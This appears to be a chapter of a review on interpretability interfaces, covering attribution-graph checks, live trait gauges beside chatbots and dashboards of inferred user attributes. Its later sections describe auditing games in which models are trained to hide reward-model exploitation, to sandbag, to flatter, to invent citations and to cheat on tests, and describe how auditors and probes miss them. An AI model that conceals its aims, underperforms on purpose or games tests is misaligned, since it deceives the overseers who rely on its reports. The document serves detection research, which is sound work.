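An analyst who receives a finished diagram needs a quick way to find its mistakes. If the features were grouped using probe prompts, the interface can show the rule and sentences that determined each feature's group, so the analyst can correct the assignment. If a language model grouped them, there is no such record, but the analyst can still open a few random members of each group and read their example texts. The analyst should also check some influential features that the model left ungrouped, because checking only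 the groups would not reveal omissions.

Example texts aren't always enough to identify what a feature represents. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented only the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They noticed such errors because they had plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these plots, a feature for any sum ending in 5 forms diagonal lines, while a feature for adding numbers with particular last digits forms isolated points. Patel and colleagues found that their automatic labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture this structure. Few topics can be plotted this completely, but an analyst can often write a few prompts on which two possible labels predict different activations.

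Software can also use the connections, which GPT-5 mini was not given. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the members of a supernode should generally promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. An interface could flag any member that does the opposite. It could also show where two automatic groupings differ, so that the analyst can check the doubtful features first.

The strongest check is to change a group's activation and see whether the model behaves as the diagram predicts. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated those for California, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels and groups before running such tests, so they could not adjust the diagram to fit the results. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source interface where users can draw groups, link them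 and test a whole group this way.

When attention is fixed, suppressing one group of features will almost always weaken the groups it feeds directly, because the graph's edges come from the same calculation. Effects further along the path and on the final answer are therefore better evidence. A successful test shows only that the group as a whole matters. If ten of its twenty features were irrelevant, the answer might still change as predicted, so the analyst also has to test parts of the group separately. Testing a random set of the same size from the same layers, as Birardi and Paulo did, shows how much of the effect any disturbance would have caused.

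### Written explanations for non-specialists

All of these tools assume the user can already read a graph. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application for a wider audience. One of its three pages shows a graph of features, layer by layer. A model that can process images uses a picture of the graph and a summary of the data to write an explanation in ordinary language. The other two explain which input words mattered and what kind of task the analyzed model seems to be performing.

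Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models, spent about an hour with all three pages. They rated each page for visual clarity, ease of use and plausibility, and answered three multiple-choice questions about it to test their understanding. Novices got 95% of the questions right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%.

Eidt and Feldhus's study can't establish their conclusion that the explanations helped to close the gap between novices and experts. Novices missed fewer than one of the nine questions on average, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal any gap. Nobody answered them without the explanations, so the students might have done equally well with the charts alone. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context.

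The interviews are more useful to a designer. Students often felt overwhelmed by displays that showed too much at once, including the main graph. They consistently praised a smaller view that shows only one chosen feature's connections, and asked for more summaries and tooltips.

ELIA also checks its own explanations. The model that wrote the text splits it into separate claims, and software compares any numbers and feature names with the data. The same model judges whether more general claims are plausible. For the main graph, 45 of 46 claims passed, including one that high activations suggest "a strong confidence in the model's output". The model approved this claim on the grounds that late layers generally combine information into a final answer, which is not evidence of confidence on that prompt. Readers have less reason to question a claim marked "verified", so the label should appear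 only on claims that the software has compared with the data.

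## Gauges of a chatbot's internal state beside the conversation

A specialist may need an hour or more to read an attribution graph, which explains a single answer, but someone chatting with a model has only a few seconds between messages. A chatbot can also drift during a long conversation, for example from useful advice to flattery, and the user may not notice because its tone stays friendly.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) presents a simple chart beside the chat that shows scores for six traits, computed from the model's activations, and updates with every message. In an experiment with 246 people, those who saw a chart gave the chatbot ratings closer to the scores than those who didn't. It is less clear whether they also understood its behaviour better, because the chart displayed those same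 scores.

### From activations to a trait score

To find out how empathy appears in the activations, the researchers instructed a small version of Llama 3.1 either to respond with compassion or to treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. They used five such pairs of opposite instructions for each trait and 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost their job. This produced 400 responses per trait. Another language model judged the responses, and the researchers discarded those that didn't show the intended behaviour.

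They then averaged the activations of one layer over the empathetic responses, did the same for the unempathetic ones, and subtracted:

$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}$$

The result $v$ is the trait vector. It is a direction inside the model, like an SAE feature, but the researchers choose its meaning in advance, as they would for a probe. The score measures how far the model's current activation $a$ extends in that direction:

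$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

where $\|v\|$ is the length of $v$. Take $v = (2, 0)$ and $a = (1, 3)$. The product $a \cdot v$ is $1 \times 2 + 3 \times 0 = 2$ and the squared length is 4, so the score is 0.5. The 3 in $a$ has no effect because $v$ doesn't point that way. Dividing by the squared length also means that the average empathetic response and the average unempathetic one are always exactly 1 apart. Finally, the software rescales each trait to run from −1 to 1, using the most extreme scores from simulated conversations.

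The software reads $a$ at the last token of the user's message, before the model starts to reply. This lets the chart update quickly, but it makes the score a forecast of the reply.

The formula doesn't put zero halfway between the two behaviours. Suppose the average activations are (5, 1) for empathetic responses and (3, 1) for unempathetic ones. Their difference is (2, 0), as before, but the averages score 2.5 and 1.5, so the chart would label both as empathetic. With averages of (−1, 1) and (−3, 1), it would label both as unempathetic. Subtracting the midpoint of the two averages from $a$ before scoring would solve this, but the published method doesn't include this step. Changes in a score are therefore easier to trust than its sign.

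### The chart, the history and the cues

Karny and colleagues limited the display to six traits to avoid overwhelming users. Four matter for a user's psychological safety: empathy, toxicity, romantic behaviour, and sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth. The other two, sophistication and roboticness, concern style. Each trait has two named ends, such as "sycophantic" and "honest".

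The main chart is a sunburst, a ring with a wedge for each of the twelve ends. Longer wedges mean higher scores. An inner ring is green beside desirable traits, red beside potentially harmful ones and grey beside neutral ones. Hovering over a wedge shows a short description and a percentage. The researchers preferred this layout to a list because no trait comes first and the outline forms a shape users can take in at a glance.

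The layout also has drawbacks. A trait can't be at both ends, so at least half of the wedges are always empty. Wedges get wider as they get longer. If the inner ring has a radius of 1, a wedge that extends by 1 covers 2.4 times the area of one that extends by 0.5, so anyone who judges by area will overestimate high scores. The experiment did not compare the sunburst with a bar chart.

The sunburst shows only one moment, so a panel below it shows the history of one trait. Each turn is a dot between the trait's two ends, with the latest at the bottom. Selecting a dot restores the sunburst from that turn and scrolls the chat to that turn's message. A user who sees a jump can then check what they had just written.

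The interface is designed to reduce change blindness, since the chat, the sunburst and the panel all change at once. After each message, the software switches the history panel to the trait whose score has changed most, names that trait in a line in the chat, and shows gentle pulses around the user's message, the latest dot and the trait's wedge.

The rule for these attention cues could fail in two ways. It sets no minimum change, so something pulses even when all six scores have barely moved, and users may learn to ignore the cues. It can also miss gradual change. If the romantic score rises by 0.05 with every message while other traits swing by 0.2, it will have risen by 0.5 after ten messages without triggering a cue. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that comparing only the last two turns is too narrow, and suggest describing longer trends. The change list for naval displays kept earlier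 changes on screen, so a slow reader could still catch up.

Nobody has tested the cues separately. The researchers switched the live sunburst, the history panel and the cues on or off together, so their results can't show whether the cues helped users, hindered them or made no difference.

### Three groups and one error score

Each participant had two ten-minute conversations. One was with a conventional assistant and the other with a chatbot whose instructions made it bold, opinionated and willing to play any character. Nobody had a chart in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups:

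- 81 people saw only a list of the traits with definitions.
- 85 people saw a static sunburst, computed from the chatbot's instructions and never updated.
- 80 people saw the dynamic version, with the live sunburst, the history panel and the cues.

Participants rated the chatbot on all six traits before and after each conversation. The researchers converted the ratings to the same scale as the scores and calculated the root mean squared error:

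$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(r_t - s_t)^2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the person's rating of trait $t$ and $s_t$ is the model's score. The main comparison used the rating after the conversation and the average score over all turns. Squaring gives extra weight to large misses. Someone who is off by 0.2 on five traits and by 1.4 on the sixth has an error of 0.6, the same as someone who is off by 0.6 on every trait.

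People with either kind of chart had lower errors than people without one, by 0.36 standard deviations (p = .008). If errors follow a bell curve, the typical person with a chart was closer to the scores than about 64% of those without. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations lower with the dynamic chart than with the static one (p = .037). Charts helped mainly in conversations with the role-playing chatbot, which participants found harder to judge.

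The static chart may have contributed little to the improvement. If the two chart groups were on average 0.36 better than the group without a chart, and 0.32 apart from each other, then the static group was only about 0.2 better and the dynamic group about 0.5. With groups of this size, a difference of 0.2 could easily be chance. The dynamic chart's advantage is also uncertain, because it was not significant when the researchers compared the ratings with the scores at the start or end of the conversation instead of the average, and they had not preregistered their hypotheses.

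Participants rated the static chart clearer, at 1.15 on a scale from −3 (confusing) to 3 (clear), compared with 0.60 for the dynamic chart. Overall ratings of practicality were similar. Participants who had the dynamic chart reported checking it more often.

Among people without a chart, confidence that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and trust rose by 0.27. People with a chart showed no such increase, which Karny and colleagues interpret as a check on overconfidence. However, they report only the change within each group, not a test of the difference between groups.

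### Agreement with the chart or accuracy about the chatbot

The error score has a serious weakness as a measure of understanding. It counts people as accurate when they agree with the numbers on the chart. Even if the chart had shown random numbers, people who saw it would have matched those numbers better than people who had not.

Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't simply have read the answer off the display, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the sunburst shows one turn at a time. But the history panel shows a trait's score at every turn, so a participant could have estimated the average without reading the chat. In this reply, they also don't address whether the scores were right.

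Their validation provides better evidence. They had a language model write chatbot instructions for ten levels of each trait, such as empathy at level 3 out of 10, with ten versions per level. The trait scores rose steadily with the requested level, which accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores for every trait. Three people, including one of the researchers, rated 60 of the instructions, and their ratings differed from the requested level by about one point on average. In simulated conversations, messages written to bring out a trait also moved its score in the intended direction.

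This is good evidence that the scores respond to something related to the traits, but weaker evidence that they predict what the chatbot will do. The scores were compared with the trait levels requested in the instructions, not with ratings of the replies, so a score that only reflected the wording of the instructions could also have matched. A close fit to a straight line also doesn't show that zero is in the right place. Some scores responded much less than others. With the assistant, messages meant to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while messages meant to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Sycophancy is one of the traits users most need a gauge for, because flattery is easy to mistake for good advice.

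One participant's conversation shows why the missing comparison matters. The participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. They looked at the dynamic chart but preferred to judge the replies directly. They found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, but the empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. The gap of 1.38 between the rating and the average score helped to put them among the 12% of participants with the largest errors.

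The researchers describe the replies as supportive on the surface and treat the participant as mistaken. But a chatbot's empathy lies largely in what it writes, so a user who receives kind replies has good reason to call it kind. The internal score might reflect a coldness that would show up later, or it might be wrong. To find out, researchers could ask people who have not seen the chart to rate the replies, and check whether low scores predict colder replies in later turns.

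Another case supports the live score. A participant saw mild empathy indicated on the static chart, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The live score, which this person couldn't see, had dropped to −0.65 after a question about retirement savings and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. The drop may reflect the topic more than the chatbot's character, though, since questions about retirement accounts seldom call for much empathy.

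In the first conversation, when nobody had a chart, people's ratings were about as far from the scores as random ratings would have been. The average error was 0.64 for the assistant and 0.69 for the role-playing chatbot. Ratings picked at random from the whole scale would have an error of about 0.58 if every score were 0, and about 0.70 if every score were 0.4 away from 0. People's ratings were no closer to the scores after ten minutes of conversation than after reading the instructions. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge the model. But most people can tell whether a chatbot has just been rude to them, so it could also be that the scores measure something other than visible behaviour, or that some of the zeros are in the wrong place.

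The paper also reports an average error of 0.33 for people with a chart. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures, since the participant it presents as the better judge in the static group had an error of 0.53.

### Other evidence about trait scores

*Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for four states, such as wellbeing and focus, in eight models. After the first turn of a conversation, the probes still distinguished between models with opposite instructions in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was significant in 31. Probe scores can therefore remain meaningful as a conversation goes on, at least when the instructions are explicit.

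A more worrying problem is that Karny and colleagues build the trait vector from the model's responses but apply it at the end of the user's message. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) points out that the direction for empathy while a model reads may differ from the direction in its own responses. A probe can also detect empathetic text without capturing what makes the model write it. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) tested for this by adding the probe's direction to the activations, which changed the behaviour of two small models 65% and 62% of the time.

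Comparing a gauge's score with the chatbot's later behaviour is a more direct test. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how close three models were to their usual character as a helpful assistant. They had a model play one of 275 roles while answering a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the usual character, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so the score accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. This makes the score useful as a warning, but insufficient for judging a chatbot on its own. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

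Lu and colleagues also found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's score. If Karny and colleagues' trait scores behave the same way, much of what a live gauge shows is the model's reaction to that message. A user who sees the empathy wedge shrink would need to ask something more personal to find out whether the chatbot itself has changed.

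### More trust but no more revisions

The same team had tested a static sunburst chart a year earlier on people designing a chatbot. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a companion that would give emotional support. About half then saw the chart, which showed eight traits predicted from their instructions, and could revise the instructions before and during a ten-minute chat.

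Participants rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. At the end, those who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more than those who didn't (5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13). However, the change in trust since the start did not differ significantly between the groups, so part of the gap may have existed before anyone saw the chart.

People with the chart did not revise their instructions more often. They wrote an average of 1.64 versions, compared with 1.58 without the chart, and the finished chatbots had similar trait scores. The chart also did not make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The task may have given them little reason to change anything, because most sensible instructions for a supportive companion produce an acceptable chatbot.

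Extra trust would be a problem if the chart was wrong, and some of its scores were weakly validated. In one validation, the link between the requested level of a trait and its score was strong for empathy and toxicity but weak for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, where the requested level accounted for only 34% of the variation. The chart drew all eight traits in the same way, so users couldn't tell which scores to doubt. A designer could fade the weakly validated wedges or leave them out.

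Participants' predictions of empathy were consistently higher than the scores, although the two correlated at 0.68. Karny and colleagues attribute such gaps to optimism. A misplaced zero point on the scoring scale would produce the same pattern, because people could rank chatbots correctly and still appear to overrate all of them.

### A dashboard that users could check for themselves

An older system, TalkTuner, avoided part of this problem by displaying something its users already knew. It used probes to estimate what a Llama 2 chatbot had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*). To get a reading, the software added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, "I think the age of this user is", and applied the probe to the activations at its last token.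 The dashboard showed the most likely category for each attribute with a percentage, and listed the other categories in a menu. It displayed "unknown" until the conversation contained enough information.

Nineteen people used it to ask for advice on clothes, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched what participants had said about themselves 78% of the time. Across all turns, the readings were correct more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). Unlike the errors in the trait-score experiment, these figures measure accuracy against information from outside the dashboard.

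One man saw that the dashboard labeled him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The reading was wrong about him but correctly described the assumption behind the chatbot's advice. Researchers evaluating such a gauge have to decide whether they want it to be accurate about the user or about the model's assumptions.

Users could also test a reading by fixing an attribute, such as setting gender to male. The software would then shift the activations in that direction and generate a new answer. One user had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives. When the user set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. In a separate test, the researchers set the status to low and asked about transport to Hawaii. The chatbot said there were no direct flights, although it had suggested some before. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers using these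 controls. A display without them would have shown users the chatbot's assumption but not how it affected the answers.

Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's message. These read the attributes slightly less accurately than the first set, but steering with them changed the chatbot's answers as intended in 93% to 100% of tests, compared with 80% to 93% for the first set. A dashboard may therefore need one probe's direction for its gauge and another's for its control.

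Correct readings made many participants trust the chatbot more, while discovering stereotypes often made them trust it less. Both reactions make sense for people who can compare a reading with their own age or gender, but nobody has that kind of private knowledge of how sycophantic a chatbot is. The participants were mostly students and researchers. Five were uncomfortable seeing the model's guesses about them.

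### Non-specialists and layer-by-layer output

Trait scores and user attributes are easy to read because researchers have already decided what each number means. A less processed display would let people look for things that nobody had defined in advance. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studied how non-specialists cope with one such display, the logit lens. It applies the model's final step to the activations at every layer, as if the model had to choose its next token immediately. The usual display is a heatmap with a column for each layer, a row for each token, and colours for how probable the top choice is.

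Before designing their own tool, the researchers held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, none of whom had done machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens in a programming notebook and then explored questions of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student gave the model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

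The student wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion from this, and other students had the same difficulty. A token that ranks highly in a middle layer may have no effect on the answer, and one example can't establish a stereotype. Another student produced more graphs than they could read. Ten of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and students struggled to connect the grid with what happens inside the model. Several asked for a way to change an activation and see whether the answer changed, as TalkTuner's controls had allowed for a few fixed attributes.

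Some students became more confident in explaining how language models work, while those who had been most confident at the start became less so. Lincroft and colleagues consider the drop a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations. The workshop had 13 volunteers from one discipline and no comparison group, so it is more useful for finding problems than for measuring them.

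PatchLens, the tool they built afterwards, puts readable tokens in the grid. A user can drag a cell from one prompt onto another to copy that activation and see whether the answer changes. In a later experiment, 61 non-specialists used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive lesson on how language models are built. PatchLens users wrote many more prompts of their own and found the session less mentally demanding. They averaged 7.4 correct answers on a 13-question test and the other group averaged 8.7, but the difference was not significant. PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher, and their ratings exceeded their test results on six of nine topics, compared with one topic for Transformer Explainer users.

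## Audits of models with a hidden behaviour

Tests of the trait gauges were difficult because nobody knows how empathetic or sycophantic a chatbot is. An auditing game avoids this problem. Researchers train a model to show a particular behaviour, such as flattering every user, and not to admit it. Analysts who don't know what the behaviour is then try to find it. Because the researchers already know the answer, they can score the analysts' conclusions instead of their confidence or how much they like the tool.

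This kind of ground truth has limits. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who built a large collection of such games called *AuditBench*, warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow extra training changes only a small, readable part of what happens inside the model. The original model can also have its own peculiarities, and an analyst who reports one gets no credit.

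### Four human teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four human teams to investigate a model with a secret aim. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers automatically and may have flaws. The researchers trained their model on made-up documents about roughly fifty of these flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. The model learned to write answers that the reward model would score highly and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, a team had to discover the aim that connected the odd recipes with dozens of other habits, not just notice the recipes.

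Three of the four teams succeeded. This is good evidence that people can solve such a problem, but it doesn't show how much a display of features adds to reading and searching text. The audit used features from an SAE whose training data included the made-up documents. But those documents describe the flaws openly, so anyone who searches the training data for the right topic can read the answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who rebuilt the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that the original model's text also revealed the flaws when sampled in unusual ways, in 1.2% of samples with one method and 11.4% with another. To measure how much the features help, researchers would have to give many teams the same text and search tools, and only half of them the feature display.

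AI agents can play the game more often than people can. An agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* could chat with the model, search its training data and look at its features. It solved the game in 13% of attempts, and both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to its successes. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, raising the success rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on others.

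A feature page could hide a useful feature. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues added up each feature's activation in the rebuilt model over many prompts and examined the top 20. One was active just where the model exploited a flaw, for example by recommending a film or urging the user to vote. But in ordinary chats with the original model, the same feature was active mainly on technical content such as chemistry. A page built from ordinary text would probably give it a label about chemistry, and an analyst skimming labels would skip it. A page for auditors should therefore put examples from the audited model next to the general ones. The researchers were unsure, though, whether finding this feature would have helped a team.

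Auditors can also use written descriptions of activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to turn an activation into a short text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. Agents with these descriptions found the root cause of the hidden behaviour more effectively than agents without them, and could do it without searching the training data. The descriptions often get details wrong; one might name a king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so a display could show those first and fade the ones that appear only once.

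### Probe scores that a team did not trust

A later auditing game with human auditors also included harmless models, which makes it possible to count false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could detect sandbagging, where a model hides how capable it is. The team judged five models, two of which were sandbagging. To mislead the team, the researchers gave some of the models harmless quirks of style.

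A team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours auditing five models, two of which were sandbagging, by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes for deception. The team classified only one model correctly. It flagged one sandbagger and all three harmless models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, the team caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but it became less suspicious of the sandbagger it had flagged before and finished with two of the five correct.

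The probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers, and relying on them would have led to somewhat better predictions. The team gave them little weight because the scores were hard to read, calibrate and validate. This was reasonable, since the harmless oddities also set off the probes, and an analyst can't tell such a false alarm from real deception by the score alone. A display could place each score on a histogram of scores from models known to be harmless, including some with odd habits, and link it to the passages that produced it. The analyst could then see whether the score was unusual and whether the probe had reacted to a lie or to a turn of phrase.

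### Fifty-six models and an AI analyst

Five models and one team are too few to compare tools. *AuditBench* has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers trained each behaviour into the models using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a more effective or a less effective method, which makes four models per behaviour.

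The analyst was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set. One set had only chat, and each of the others added one tool to it.

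| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three simple ways of sampling more text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with batches of varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another AI auditor | 30.9% |
| Replies from the model while software pushed its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the best tools, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them, and returned every prompt with its reply, without looking inside the audited model. In the simple versions, the agent had the same access but had to think of each prompt itself, and it did no better than with chat alone. So having varied prompts written and run for it helped this agent more than the access itself.

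The five tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about four percentage points. SAE features gave little benefit for any type of model.

These success rates count only correct guesses. The agent could assume that every model had a hidden behaviour, and nine wrong guesses didn't lower its score if the tenth was right. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether a tool would have prevented false alarms, which were the human team's main problem in the sandbagging game.

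### Filtering the features

Raw SAE output would have been too much for the agent to process. The software ran 50 general questions through the model, such as what its goal was, and took the 50 most active features at every token. Even with only 20 tokens per question, that would produce 50,000 feature labels.

A language model filtered the features in two steps. It first removed those about punctuation, single words, code syntax and general assistant behaviour, with instructions to exclude anything doubtful. It then scored each token from 0 to 1 on how well its remaining features fitted a common theme, and the software dropped tokens that scored below 0.4. The researchers had tried eleven thresholds on 12 of the models and kept the one that most often left features pointing to the known behaviour. Lower thresholds let through too much noise, and higher ones removed too much evidence.

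When features are filtered for a common theme, a single revealing feature among many unrelated ones would get a low score and be removed. The instructions also excluded features about the model's identity and communication style, although several of the hidden behaviours, including flattery and growing enthusiasm, are matters of style. Finally, general questions may never activate features for a behaviour that appears only in a particular context. A display that filters this heavily should show how many features it has removed and let the analyst see a random sample of them.

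The features did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws. For one of them, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The list contained features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successful attempts.

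### Why accurate evidence did not lead to correct answers

*AuditBench* also tested the tools without the agent. A model informed of the hidden behaviour checked whether a tool's output pointed towards it. Some tools that passed this test still didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent underused good tools. One simple sampling tool went unopened in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. With this tool, the agent found certain behaviours in only about 15% of attempts, although the batch version revealed them reliably. People can behave similarly, as Kunar's students did when they had to request the boxes on mammograms. An audit display could run a first batch before the analyst arrives and open with the results. It could also list the tools and topics the analyst hasn't tried.

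The agent also had trouble picking out the relevant evidence. Summaries from the other AI auditor described many dramatic situations, and agents that read them tested the model themselves only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their tests to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries hardly ever considered. The summaries made some behaviours easier to find and others harder. With them, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but found a behaviour about animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

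Pushing the model towards honesty produced a different kind of noise: the model often confessed to faults it didn't have. A display could pair each suspicious reply with an ordinary version of the model's reply to the same test. If the ordinary version makes the same confession, the confession is not evidence of a planted behaviour. To reduce the summaries' influence on the analyst, the display could hide them until the analyst has written down a few ideas, as the forcing designs for AI advice did.

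Finally, the agent often saw the right evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test results. The SAE list included a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. Another model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this change directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

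Here a display could prompt the analyst to enter at least two explanations of each finding and a test that would distinguish them. For the enthusiastic model, the analyst could hold a long conversation about a neutral topic without expressing any opinions. A model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on would still do so, but a sycophantic model would have little to agree with. A chart of enthusiasm by turn would show the pattern more clearly than separate summaries.

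The gap also means that researchers can't evaluate a display just by checking whether the answer is on the screen. Someone who already knows the answer can recognise the relevant feature much more easily than an analyst who has to guess what it means. The suggested changes are still hypotheses, because none has a published test in this setting.

### What an AI analyst can show about people

Anthropic gives practical reasons for using AI agents in these tests. A person who has learned the answer can't take the same test again, human auditors differ in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. An agent can start from the same position any number of times, so it is useful for checking whether a tool's output contains usable information and for rejecting weak designs before people spend days on them.

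Results from an agent can't show whether a layout works for people. The *AuditBench* agent read text, so its success rates don't measure the effects of colour, position, clutter or change blindness. It also didn't get bored by a long series of harmless results. Anthropic found that its agents shared some failings with human auditors but had others, such as losing track of a long investigation, and that this limits how much they can show about which tools would help people. *AuditBench* acknowledges that a more capable agent might also make better use of the same tools.

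The sandbagging game suggests that people share at least two of the agent's difficulties. The team made little use of a probe that would have helped, and mistook harmless oddities for signs of sandbagging.

Other direct evidence from people is limited but discouraging for feature displays. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used SAE features to describe how AI agents behave during training. Automatic evaluation found 90% of the resulting groups of features significant. But in two user studies, even features that seemed interesting and helpful could be worse than useless to people. Some of the hypotheses based on features helped with predictions. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, human experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools explained features less well than an AI agent or a standard automatic method did. Software scored the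 explanations, so the scores may undervalue those that are easy for a person to use.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that were trying to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. This task was easier than the other games because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage. The result also doesn't show how much the person and the agent each contributed.

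### Predicting what a changed prompt would do

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues get ground truth without planting a hidden behaviour in the model. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model will behave when the prompt changes.

In one example, a user asked Gemma 3 to explain a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. When called with 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. The names of the inputs were the cause: when an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

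The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, which left out doubtful cases. An AI predictor read the original conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The main score was

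$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{true}} > p_{\text{false}})$$

which is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. Like $d'$, the measure doesn't depend on how readily the predictor answers yes.

Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations. On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3, none of the tools improved the score:

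| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With answers to questions about activations | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With written descriptions of activations | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The tools did change individual predictions. With the written descriptions, Opus was right about 63% of the true claims, down from 73%, and about 81% of the false ones, up from 74%. Its sensitivity ($d'$) fell only slightly, from 1.26 to 1.21, while its response bias ($c$) rose from 0.02 to 0.27. The descriptions made Opus less likely to say that an edit mattered, but no better at telling which edits did.

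One wrong prediction shows how this can happen. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Since xqc is a famous streamer, the descriptions of Gemma's activations were full of references to famous streamers. The predictor, given these descriptions, predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it stopped the behaviour. When it was not given the descriptions, the predictor had correctly identified where the name came from.

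The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but they stated the link between them for only 3 of 479 true claims. Attribution graphs are meant to show such links, but the study didn't test them. It also excluded tools that change the model's activations, because using them comes close to running the experiment itself.

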